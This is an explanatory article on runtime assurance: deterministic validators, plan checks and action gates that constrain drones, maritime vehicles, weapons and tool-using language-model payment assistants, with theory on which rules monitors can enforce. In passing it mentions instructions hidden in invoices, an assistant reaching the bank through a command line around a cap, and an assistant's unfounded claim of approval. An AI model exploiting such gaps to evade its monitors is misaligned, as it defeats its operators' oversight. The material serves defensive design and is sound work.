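# Independent deterministic validators for autonomous systems

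## What is checked, by what, and when

An independent deterministic validator is software that runs beside an autonomous system and checks its proposed work against fixed written rules, called the specification. The autonomous system, or agent, may be a drone, a factory robot, or a language model that books flights and moves money by calling other programs. When the validator rejects a proposal, a simpler and more trusted behaviour, called the recovery function, can take over, such as flying a drone home and landing it. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance because a monitor and a recovery function limit what an unverified function can do while it runs. The operator is the person who assigns the work, receives the alerts and is responsible for the result.

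A validator can err by letting a dangerous action through (a miss) or by stopping an acceptable one (a false block). Counting these errors does not show how much the validator lowers the hazard level, which is the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. It also does not show how the validator affects the operator's trust, which is a belief about the agent, or reliance, which is how much the operator actually depends on the agent.

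### Why testing the agent is not enough

The obvious alternative is to run the agent in trials until the record looks good enough. For the most demanding uses, arithmetic rules this out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a requirement typical of aircraft control: a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure must be

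10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If n copies are tested and each failed copy is replaced, the expected wait for r failures is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. One copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies would still need about 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is weak evidence. Repairing bugs as they turn up does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from an earlier experiment, and for one program the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

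Most agents face a much looser requirement. If a company can tolerate one bad payment in 10,000, about 30,000 independent test payments without an error would support that rate at 95% confidence, which is feasible. But the result applies only to the version tested, and retraining produces a different version. It also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, which an attacker can undermine by hiding an instruction in an invoice. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) made this point about the "tiger teams" that try to break into computers. Such teams can reveal flaws, but a failed attempt does not show that the system is secure.

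With a validator, engineers have to prove that the validator and recovery function will contain a dangerous climb command, not that the agent will never issue one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this is generally easier, because the proof can ignore everything that makes the agent good at its job. For example, the altitude check on a crop-photography drone needs height, speed and a model of how the aircraft moves, but nothing about photography. The proof also does not get harder as the agent grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the agent.

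The approach only works if the validator is small enough to analyse. It is software too, so the same limits on testing apply to it, and a large validator would be a second component that nobody can vouch for. The guarantee also covers only a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that it no longer holds when the real aircraft departs significantly from the model. They don't treat runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the agent.

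### One request, three checks

Task limits are conditions that someone attaches to a task when assigning it. For example, an operator might restrict a survey drone to one field, a ceiling of 120 m, and 30 minutes in the air, including a 5-minute reserve. A company might limit a payments assistant, a language model with access to the company's bank account, to sending $1,000 per recipient per day.

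The validator can first check a task when it is assigned. It can refuse the drone's task if the field lies outside the area where the operator may fly, or if the battery will not last 30 minutes. For language-model agents, *ActGov* (2026) restricts each task at the outset to only the tool permissions it needs, so an assistant with invoices to pay need not have a tool for deleting files. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) adds an even earlier check by vetting each tool before any agent may use it, and later authorises individual calls in the context of the task.

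Next the agent proposes a sequence of actions, and a plan check tests the whole sequence before any of it begins. Suppose the drone's plan takes 27 minutes, including the flight home. That is less than 30, but only 25 minutes are available to use, so the check rejects the plan and the agent drops some passes to get down to 24. The payments assistant proposes $600 to a seed merchant, $300 to a haulier and then another $500 to the seed merchant. Each payment is under the cap, but the merchant's total of $1,100 is too high, so this plan fails too. Giving the agent the rules in advance may help. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy when the request arrives and adds it to the model's context, which helps the model plan within it, but still checks every tool call.

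Each action has to be checked again just before it takes effect, because a plan is a forecast and conditions can change after it passes. Suppose the assistant's revised plan pays the merchant $600 today and $500 tomorrow. Before the first payment goes out, another session of the same assistant, working for a different employee, sends the merchant $450. The $600 payment would now bring the day's total to $1,050, which is over the limit, so the action gate that performs this final check blocks it. Similarly, the drone meets a headwind, and at minute 22 it still has two passes to fly and is three minutes from home. The gate blocks the next pass, and the recovery function lands the aircraft at minute 25 with the reserve intact.

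A gate without a plan check would have respected the same limits, but it would have paid the merchant's first $600 and then refused the $500, leaving the job unfinished.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes policies that a gate can check from the current call alone from those that depend on earlier events. A ban on a tool requires only the current call, but the daily cap also requires a reliable ledger, because whether a $600 payment is acceptable depends on how much has already been paid that day. The code can still be short, as in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), where the gates are small Python tests on a tool call's arguments and the state of a database. Both the cap and the drone's ceiling are safety properties, which means that any violation happens at a recognisable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards.

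A gate may also have verdicts other than allow and deny. *Agentao* (2026) has a third, which is to prompt a person to decide. A payment can usually wait in a queue overnight with little harm, but an aircraft is still moving and needs something to do next, so just refusing its command may be useless. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) drew the same distinction for factories in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Their design includes an optional safety controller for equipment that does not fail safely by itself.

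### Deterministic and independent

A deterministic validator gives the same verdict whenever the inputs and the stored state are the same. An investigator can therefore reproduce a bad decision and test a repair against it. Using a language model as the judge generally makes this harder. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that one such design's enforcement degrades when the judging model is replaced.

A deterministic validator can still give the wrong verdict. Suppose the programmer who writes the payment cap identifies recipients by bank account number, and the seed merchant has two accounts. The gate will consistently pass $1,000 to each account every day, $2,000 in all. The same programmer would probably repeat the misreading in the tests, so the tests would pass. Ravindran and Deochake's deterministic vetting rules reached 88% accuracy on 16 tools at their best setting, which means about two wrong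 verdicts.

A validator can also be deterministic for only part of the path from action to verdict. *ActGov* uses a language model to extract some of the facts about a call, such as where a parameter came from, and then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. The same facts always produce the same verdict, but the model may not extract the same facts each time it sees the same call. Extracting these facts is still a much narrower task for the model than judging whether the action is safe.

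Independence means not sharing the agent's code, data, sensors, hardware or makers, and each of these is a matter of degree. If the drone's altimeter reads 15 m low, an agent that appears to be holding 110 m is actually flying at 125 m. A validator written by a different company and running on its own processor, but using the same altimeter, compares 110 m with the 120 m limit and allows the flight to continue. Separate code does not protect against this fault, but a second source of height would, together with a rule for what to do when the two sources disagree.

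A language model's own account of events can mislead a validator, as a bad altimeter can. *NOMOS* collects facts only from real tool results and what the user typed, so it disregards an assistant's claim that a manager approved the payment. This makes the gate more independent of the agent, though an incorrect ledger would still mislead both.

Having separate teams write the programs is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because two teams can misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. Fault-tolerant software often relies on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment could justify this assumption at very low failure rates, and that the arguments for taking it as an axiom are not strong enough.

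### The arrangement in ASTM F3269

Aviation has a standardized form of runtime assurance, set out in F3269, which the international standards body ASTM issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. It covers aircraft with functions that were not developed under the usual aerospace assurance processes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, contains the definitions.

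The agent is the Complex Function, and the aircraft or subsystem that receives its output is the Larger System. Around the Complex Function stand four components, all of which need evidence of adequate rigour:

- The Input Manager takes in trusted and untrusted data, checks them for consistency, and gives the other components only data that they may rely on. The drone's bad altimeter is a problem for this component.
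- The Safety Monitor continuously evaluates the aircraft, the Complex Function or both, and selects which function should be in control.
- The RTA Switch (for run-time assurance) carries out that selection, so that the aircraft receives exactly one output.
- One or more Recovery Functions produce outputs intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that drafted the revision, explains that the Safety Monitor may watch only the aircraft's behaviour and never inspect the agent's output. In that case it is not strictly an action gate, because a bad command takes effect and the monitor has to detect the consequences in time.

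The monitor needs two limits to act in time. The aircraft must never cross the Predefined Bound, and any violation counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the agent did. The trigger threshold, at which the monitor acts, lies inside that bound. The 2017 text adds up the delays between the two: processing sensor data, reaching a decision, starting the recovery, and completing the manoeuvre. In an invented example, the drone climbs at 4 m/s, the first three delays total half a second, and the drone can slow its climb by 2 m/s every second. It rises 2 m before the recovery starts and another 4 m while levelling off, so the monitor must act at 114 m to hold a 120 m ceiling. A 3 m margin for error lowers the trigger threshold to 111 m.

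At a climb of 1 m/s, the same sum without the margin is 0.75 m. A fixed threshold of 111 m would therefore interrupt level flight at 115 m, even though that flight breaks no rule. The 2021 edition permits thresholds that vary with conditions, and the 2017 edition urged manufacturers to limit false triggers because they undermine users' confidence.

Nagarajan and colleagues require two things at every operating point of the agent. Some monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour there and trigger a suitable recovery, and some recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe there. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the agent to operate at that point. For example, if a drone's recovery is to fly home using satellite positioning, it should not survey areas where the signal drops out. The checking components must meet the assurance level that the agent's job would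 otherwise have demanded of the agent, but the agent itself need not.

The final edition has a broader title, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), and a human may serve as the Complex Function or a Recovery Function. The software can override a pilot, or a pilot can take over from the software. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so designers who follow it still have to deal separately with some of the ways agent and checker can fail together.

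### Where the idea came from

F3269 grew out of work on fighter aircraft. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace it to NASA's research on automatic ground collision avoidance. They describe the general scheme as a "deterministic safety net" around a complex or untrusted system.

The underlying design is older and comes from industrial control. In 1995 Sha and colleagues, at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, were trying to help factories that kept outdated software because the last attempt to change it had stopped production. Their Simplex architecture lets a new controller run while trusted software can take back control. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls unless a computer keeps balancing it, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the application software. They reported that the bugs could not make the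 control worse. This was the builders' own demonstration on one apparatus, and a proof that the design works would have to come from control theory.

Sorting a list illustrates the logic without any physics. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, supposes a fast sorting program that cannot be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program runs first, under a timer, and may rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. If it finishes in time, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program is late or its output fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The restriction on changing items matters as much as the check, because a program that deleted every item would otherwise pass.

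A program can fully check the result of a sort, but Sha notes that this may be impossible for a flight command. Simplex instead checks whether the resulting state would still be within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. It rejects the command if the state might fall outside that range, and otherwise allows it without establishing that it is correct. Similarly, the payment gate can check whether paying an invoice would break the cap, but not whether the invoice is genuine.

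Computer security developed its own checker to guard against hostile users. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. He said the mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough to analyze and test completely. One Honeywell operating system of the time was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and it also suspended its own memory checks while doing privileged work for a user.

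For agents that call tools, the requirement that the check always run may be the easiest to break by accident. A $1,000 cap on the payment tool does little if the assistant can also open a command line and reach the bank from there. Under Anderson's rule, any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test completely.

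## Formal designs for limiting the task and checking the plan

A validator can only check a limit written in a form software can test, such as "stay 50 m from the road" rather than "be careful near the road". *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) presents a detailed way to write such limits into the orders given to unmanned vehicles at sea. The group, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted human commanders to remain responsible for vehicles that may be out of contact for long periods.

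### Orders with limits attached

One example is a small submarine with five tasks: search Area A, take an environmental sample there, search Area B, meet a second vehicle in Area C, and go to a recovery position. Each task must be a behaviour that people already trust the vehicle to perform, or a combination of such behaviours. The vehicle must also detect when it has finished a task and when it cannot finish.

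Throughout the mission, the submarine must know its position accurately enough and be able to detect ships within 5,000 m. Other limits apply to particular tasks. During the first four tasks, for instance, it must stay at least 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep. An order can also require a person's permission before a task starts.

Every task ends in success, failure or an imminent breach of a limit, and the orders give the next task for each outcome. If the submarine searches Area A and fails, it searches Area B next. If it is about to break a limit while searching Area A, it skips Area B and heads for the rendezvous. If success and failure were the only outcomes, an imminent breach would count as a failure and the submarine would go on to Area B, even if the cause was a navigation fault that would be just as bad there.

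The designers prohibit loops at this top level, so no task can run twice. Five tasks with three outcomes each can therefore unfold in at most 3⁵ = 243 ways. The version of the example with only success and failure can unfold in 18 ways. A person can rehearse each of them at a keyboard by acting as the vehicle and typing each task's outcome.

Individual tasks can be much less predictable. A search may contain loops, and the designers accept that it might one day contain machine-learning software. If a task runs too long, a timer ends it and reports a failure, much like the timer on Sha's fast sorting program. The orders already specify how to respond to a failure.

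Software then checks the orders twice before launch. The first check covers syntax, such as whether a rectangular search area has a corner, a width and a height. The second covers meaning, using an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations that can hold between them. In this ontology, a mission starts with exactly one task, and every other task must be reachable from it. A vehicle may take the mission only if it can perform every task and detect every limit. An order to keep 1,000 m away from ships fails this check if the submarine has no sensor that can detect ships.

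The second check was incomplete. The designers had trouble expressing "every task" and "every limit" in their ontology language and described this as continuing work. They also needed separate software to enforce the ban on loops. Neither check can catch wrong orders that are well formed and feasible. If an operator types a ceiling of 210 m for the survey drone when the limit should be 120 m, the orders pass both checks as long as the drone can measure its height.

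Brutzman and colleagues set three requirements that have to hold before an operator can reasonably take responsibility for a mission:

- Semantic correctness: the operator fully understands the orders, and can establish that the mission will move from task to task as intended in all foreseeable circumstances.
- Consistent clarity: the vehicle executes the same description that the operator approved, so nothing can change its meaning between approval and execution.
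- Executable composition: the orders contain only behaviours that people trust this vehicle to perform and limits that it can monitor continually.

The group's sea trials support only part of this. Two of the school's submarines, Phoenix and Aries, ran missions in Monterey Bay under earlier versions of the software. Only Aries had branches for failed tasks, and neither vehicle had the third branch for an imminent breach of a limit, which the designers tested only in simulation. A later project at the school, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, follows the same order of work. It expresses a mission as an ontology, tests the logic, and refines the mission in simulation until it is ready to implement.

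### Time and area limits in US weapons policy

The US Department of Defense applies limits of this kind to autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for training and procedures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

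The area limit was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the earlier version limited only time. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2023 version loosened the policy by requiring only "sufficient confidence" in these results, where the 2012 version required measures to "ensure" them.

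The paragraph contains no figures, so the strength of the limit depends on the commander. Six hours over 500 km² would satisfy its wording as well as five minutes over 1 km², if that was the intention. It also does not specify whether separate software, the weapon's own software or a person with a clock should do the checking. If jamming cuts the radio link, the weapon cannot contact its operator, so it has to end the engagement.

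### From a plan to a verdict

A plan check needs a description of the world, a description of what each action does to it, and a rule. The first two come from automated planning, a branch of computer science that dates back to the 1970s and earlier. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the standard definitions. A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action a has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. Performing a in state s produces the state

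γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

For the payments assistant, the action "pay invoice 17" might have the precondition that invoice 17 is open. The action makes "invoice 17 is paid" true and "invoice 17 is open" false. A plan that pays the invoice twice fails at the second payment, because the precondition no longer holds.

The check applies the plan's actions in order from the starting state, which gives a finite sequence of states called a trace. It then tests the trace against a rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating when conditions hold. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, write this condition as π ⊨ φ, meaning that the trace of plan π satisfies rule φ. The "always" operator, G, requires a condition to hold in every state of the trace, and the "eventually" operator, F, requires it to hold in at least one. The drone's ceiling is written as G(height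 ≤ 120), and the requirement to land as F(landed).

The landing rule is easy to judge because the trace is finite. A plan has a last action, so a validator can check the whole plan and reject it if the drone never lands. If a flight had no fixed end, the drone could always land later, and no observation could prove that it had broken the rule.

Battery limits need numbers as well as facts. Let t be the minutes flown so far and r the minutes needed to fly home from the current position. For the survey drone's 30 minutes in the air and 5-minute reserve, the rule is

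G(t + r + 5 ≤ 30).

The 27-minute plan that failed earlier consists of a 24-minute survey and a 3-minute flight home. At take-off, the sum is 0 + 0 + 5 = 5, which satisfies the rule, but at the end of the survey it is 24 + 3 + 5 = 32, which breaks the rule. Suppose the agent cuts the survey to 20 minutes.

| Plan | Survey | Return | Reserve | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 24 | 3 | 5 | 32 | Rejected |
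| Shorter survey | 20 | 3 | 5 | 28 | Approved |
| Shorter survey, headwind | 20 | 6 | 5 | 31 | Rejected |

The last two rows list the same actions, but a headwind has doubled the flight home, so the approval no longer holds. With r at 6, the drone has to turn back by minute 19. If its software reruns the check before then, the drone can skip the last minute of the survey and keep the full reserve. If the software first detects the wind at minute 20, the drone will land at minute 26 with 4 minutes left, and no change to the plan can restore the full reserve.

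A simpler rule, G(t ≤ 25), gives the same three verdicts before take-off. But in flight it would not detect a violation until after minute 25, when the drone would still be short of home. Including the return time lets one rule serve for both the plan check and the action gate.

The trace also has to be detailed enough to show violations. If the drone climbs to 130 m halfway through a pass and returns to 110 m by the end, a trace that records its height only between passes satisfies the ceiling rule, even though the flight would break it.

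A more basic difficulty with language-model agents is that they may have no complete plan to check. Dantas and colleagues note that most deployed agents decide what to do next based on what they find. For example, an assistant that must open an invoice to identify the payee can offer only a partial plan at the start, and a check of that plan covers only the steps in it.

### Whether the rule means what the person meant

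A check can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. For example, a manager might say that payments over $500 need her approval. The correct rule is G(over $500 → approved), where the arrow means "if the first is true, the second must be too". If someone reverses the arrow and writes G(approved → over $500), the check wrongly passes an unapproved payment of $900, because the rule only restricts approved payments. It also wrongly blocks an approved payment of $200.

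In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models translated most of the test requirements well when given just a few examples, but they often reversed the "if" and "then" parts of one requirement. Every model correctly translated another requirement that human raters had judged hard. So a person may not be able to guess which translations need a second look.

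A subtler problem is that the "until" operator of temporal logic, in its usual form, requires the awaited event to happen eventually. Under this reading of "Don't pay until the manager approves", a plan that files the invoice, never gets approval and pays nobody would fail, although the manager would have no objection to it.

Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a planning language were semantically correct on *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues first released in July 2024. GPT-4o scored 24.8% with no examples, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after further training on the task. Some smaller models scored lower than both.

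In *Planetarium*, a model receives an English description of a situation and a goal, along with a file that defines the available actions, and must write the situation and goal in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Software grades each answer by turning it and the correct version into graphs, filling in any facts the goal implies, and looking for a way to match the objects so that the two graphs are identical. An answer that describes the right problem in a different way therefore still counts as correct.

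GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of its answers, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. Only 24.8% were correct, so about 70% were solvable descriptions of the wrong problem. A company that checked only whether a planner could find a solution would have accepted nearly all the translations.

Zuo and colleagues found that a significant portion of the errors behind the low scores came from models adding object types that the supplied files did not use, and scores rose considerably when the grading ignored this. These errors are more a failure to follow the given format than a misunderstanding of the English. *Planetarium* also tests only starting situations and goals. Dantas and colleagues rightly warn that wrong preconditions and effects can give "false assurance", but the benchmark supplied both, so it did not test for such errors. It did not test safety rules either.

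Later results vary widely with the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. By contrast, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o captured the meaning of only 8.3% of requirements when translating them into temporal logic, or 14.7% when given five examples.

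For the game testers' goals, a model only had to state what should be true at the end. The requirements in *NeuroNL2LTL* had nested conditions about time, and the model also had to use the system's existing names for facts. GPT-4o mostly failed at the names. If a drone's software records "low battery" and the translated rule refers to "power shortage", the rule looks reasonable but is never triggered. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

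Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tried to catch errors in translations from English to PDDL before anyone uses them. Their software checks that the PDDL is valid, that it fits the supplied domain, and that a planner can find a plan for it that passes a separate validator. A language model then compares the PDDL with the original English. If any check fails, the model that wrote the PDDL gets the criticism and tries again, up to three attempts in all. They ran most of the tests on GPT-4.1 mini and repeated them with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

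The newer models showed the same general pattern. Translations often passed every check and still differed from the reference answer, especially in PDDL 2.1, the version that handles numbers and time and is needed to express a battery reserve. Some of these differences may be harmless. Outside the domains that *Planetarium* supports, the comparison checks whether the translation and the reference list the same facts, and two different lists can describe the same problem. But the checks could not distinguish harmless differences from serious ones.

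Length also seems to be a problem. In *A Pilot Benchmark for NL-to-FOL Translation in Planetary Exploration* (2026), models translated whole mission descriptions into logic in a single pass. They tended to omit details from later in the text and failed to preserve the order of events. This was a small test with basic prompts, but a real translation could plausibly fail by missing a limit on the last page of an order.

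Current models can probably translate a short goal in a familiar setting. The evidence here does not support letting one translate a long order with deadlines and reserves without human review. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that ask the user about ambiguous wording or break a long requirement into simpler parts. These tools reduce errors but do not guarantee that the translation preserves the original meaning.

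The Naval Postgraduate School's requirement of consistent clarity implies a stricter procedure, in which the operator approves the formula. An operator who approves only an English sentence, which a model then turns into a formula, has not approved what the validator will enforce. Someone who cannot read temporal logic could still judge examples of what the formula would allow and block. Software could show the manager that her rule would pass an unapproved $900 payment and block an approved $200 one, and she would see that something was wrong.

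### Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

Even if the rule is right and the vehicle obeys it, people disagree about whether the person who set the limits controls what the vehicle does, and this matters most for weapons.

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that people can supervise autonomous systems ethically without constant communication. The orders given to these systems would include no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions. The group compares this to navies, where a senior officer is responsible for ships that may be far away and out of contact, and controls them through clear orders and knowledge of what their crews can do. They say responsibility depends on being able to foresee the results, and that rehearsing every branch of a mission before launch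 makes this possible.

Things can enter the area after launch. A commander might see that a 4 km² area contains only armoured vehicles and authorise a weapon to attack them for the next 30 minutes. If an ambulance drives in at minute 10, the commander has made no decision about it, and what happens depends on whether the weapon recognises it as an ambulance. Rehearsing the mission does not help, because the person at the keyboard types "success" for "find and attack a target" without knowing what the target will be.

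Tighter limits on area and time make it less likely that the situation will change after launch. In an invented example, unexpected vehicles enter each square kilometre at random, one every two hours on average. Over 4 km² and half an hour, the expected number of arrivals is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Over 1 km² and six minutes, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance is about 5%. Much of what the commander knew at launch can therefore remain true over a small area and a short time, but very little of it will if the limits allow hours over a large area, even though they were set in advance.

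Requiring an operator's permission for each attack, which the school's design allows for, would deal with the ambulance more directly. It only works while the operator has a link, enough time and a good enough view of the target. If the link fails, the weapon can't fire, so the system depends more on constant communication, which setting limits in advance was meant to reduce.

The US directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not settle the matter. Scharre points out that the wording has not changed since 2012. The requirement is easiest to defend for systems that protect a ship or base against incoming missiles, because the weapon guards a known location and the targets are objects. The directive exempts such systems from special senior review if an operator supervises them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called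 the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons.

Brutzman and colleagues also hold that anyone who deploys a system capable of lethal force is liable for what it does, even if nobody foresaw it. This ensures that someone answers for the harm, but it doesn't establish control, because a person can be liable for an event they couldn't influence.

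Limits set in advance are more convincing when they restrict the harm itself. If the payments assistant can send each recipient at most $1,000 a day, that is the most the company can lose daily to a recipient whose fraudulent invoice arrives after someone has assigned the task, whether or not the assistant recognises the fraud. A fraudster who poses as ten recipients could take $10,000, so the company would also need a cap on the total. With both caps, it knows its maximum daily loss before the assistant starts work. Limiting a weapon to an area and a deadline doesn't give the commander a comparable maximum for how many people it might kill.

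## Theorems on which rules a check before each action can enforce

A plan check can reject a plan in which the drone never lands, because the plan has a last action. An action gate can check only the actions so far and the one that the agent proposes next. There are therefore some rules that no gate can enforce, and computer scientists have worked out which ones.

### Monitors that can only watch and stop

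Schneider proved the basic result in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if its next step would break a rule, such as firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation happens at a recognisable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards.

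The proof starts from the fact that the monitor observes only one run of the program, so it can enforce only rules that each run passes or fails by itself. Suppose a company wants its assistant's emails to reveal nothing about salaries. Whether an email reveals something about them depends on whether the assistant would have written something different if the salaries had been different, which the monitor can't check because it observes only the actual run.

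The monitor must also decide using only the steps taken so far. It cannot allow a breach because a later step could correct it, since the program might stop before taking that step. An enforceable rule must therefore count any run that is in breach at some point as a violation, whatever happens afterward. Finally, the monitor has to act at a particular moment, so every violation must occur within a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

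Schneider describes the monitors as security automata, which are machines that change state as the program runs. One of his examples prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that has no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

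This gives the company a crude way to protect its salary data. If the assistant can send nothing after opening the salary file, no later email can leak what was in it. But the rule also blocks harmless emails, such as one about lunch. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule enforces any looser rule that follows from it, but also prohibits harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs.

Many useful rules for language-model agents are safety properties that depend on the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's customer service agent, which must identify a customer before opening an order. Under the paper's version of this rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already searched for the customer successfully, the order exists, and the order belongs to that customer. The agent can break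 the rule only by opening an order, so software can enforce it by blocking any attempt that doesn't meet these conditions.

Rules that require an action are harder to enforce. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block everything else the seller tries, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can stop acting. "Every customer who pays gets served" is not a safety property, since the service could always come later.

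These monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. A rule with a deadline, such as "Deliver within three minutes of a request", is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment. But Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot stop time.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues determined exactly which rules a monitor can enforce by separating the actions it can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation occurs at an action that the monitor can prevent. "No login for three minutes after a failure" meets this condition because the monitor can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. The delivery deadline does not, because it is violated at a tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

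"Land by minute 30" fails the test in the same way, but a gate can enforce "start no new pass after minute 22", which meets it. The recovery function has to land the drone in time, and whether it can depends on how the aircraft moves.

### Holding actions back

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. An edit automaton can hold an action back while the program carries on as if the action had succeeded. It releases the action once the sequence of actions so far satisfies the rule, similar to how databases handle transactions.

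Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor holds each payment until the assistant sends the confirmation, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, the monitor never releases the payment. The actions that have taken effect therefore satisfy the rule at every moment.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any reasonable renewal property. A property is reasonable if software can decide whether a finite run satisfies it and if doing nothing satisfies it. It is a renewal property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. The rule that payments must alternate with confirmations has this form because it holds again after each confirmation, when the monitor can release what it is holding. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce strictly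 more properties than monitors that only stop a program.

Even this method fails when jobs overlap. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always starts the next payment before confirming the last one: pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, and so on. It eventually confirms every payment, but from the first payment onward at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that has to preserve the order of the actions would therefore hold them all forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with a program that opens and closes files or other resources.

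Holding back an action also fails when the program needs the action's real result to continue. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. If a confirmation must quote the bank's reference number, the assistant cannot write the confirmation while the monitor is holding the payment, because the bank has not issued a number.

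### Gates on actions that nobody can undo

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents that call tools. Much of the mathematics is older, as Ray acknowledges, but the setting differs from Schneider's. A tool call can carry any amount or any name, and it may be impossible to undo. The gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. It can allow the action, block it, or substitute another.

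Ray requires two things of a gate:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the rule.
- Transparency: if everything the agent proposes complies with the rule, the gate lets each action through unchanged when the agent proposes it.

A gate that blocks everything is sound, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Enforcing a rule requires both.

The definition of transparency refers only to agents that never propose a violation, but the guarantee also covers agents that do. The gate's history contains only actions that took effect, so a blocked proposal leaves it unchanged. If the assistant proposes a forbidden payment and then an acceptable one, the gate must therefore allow the acceptable one, just as it would have without the forbidden proposal. Schneider's monitor would have terminated the program when the assistant proposed the forbidden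 payment.

In the main theorem, Ray proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the rule's good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite sequence of actions after which the rule can still be satisfied. The theorem excludes rules that no run could satisfy. The gate's memory may contain a fixed set of states, some stored values, and counters, including a separate counter for each payment recipient.

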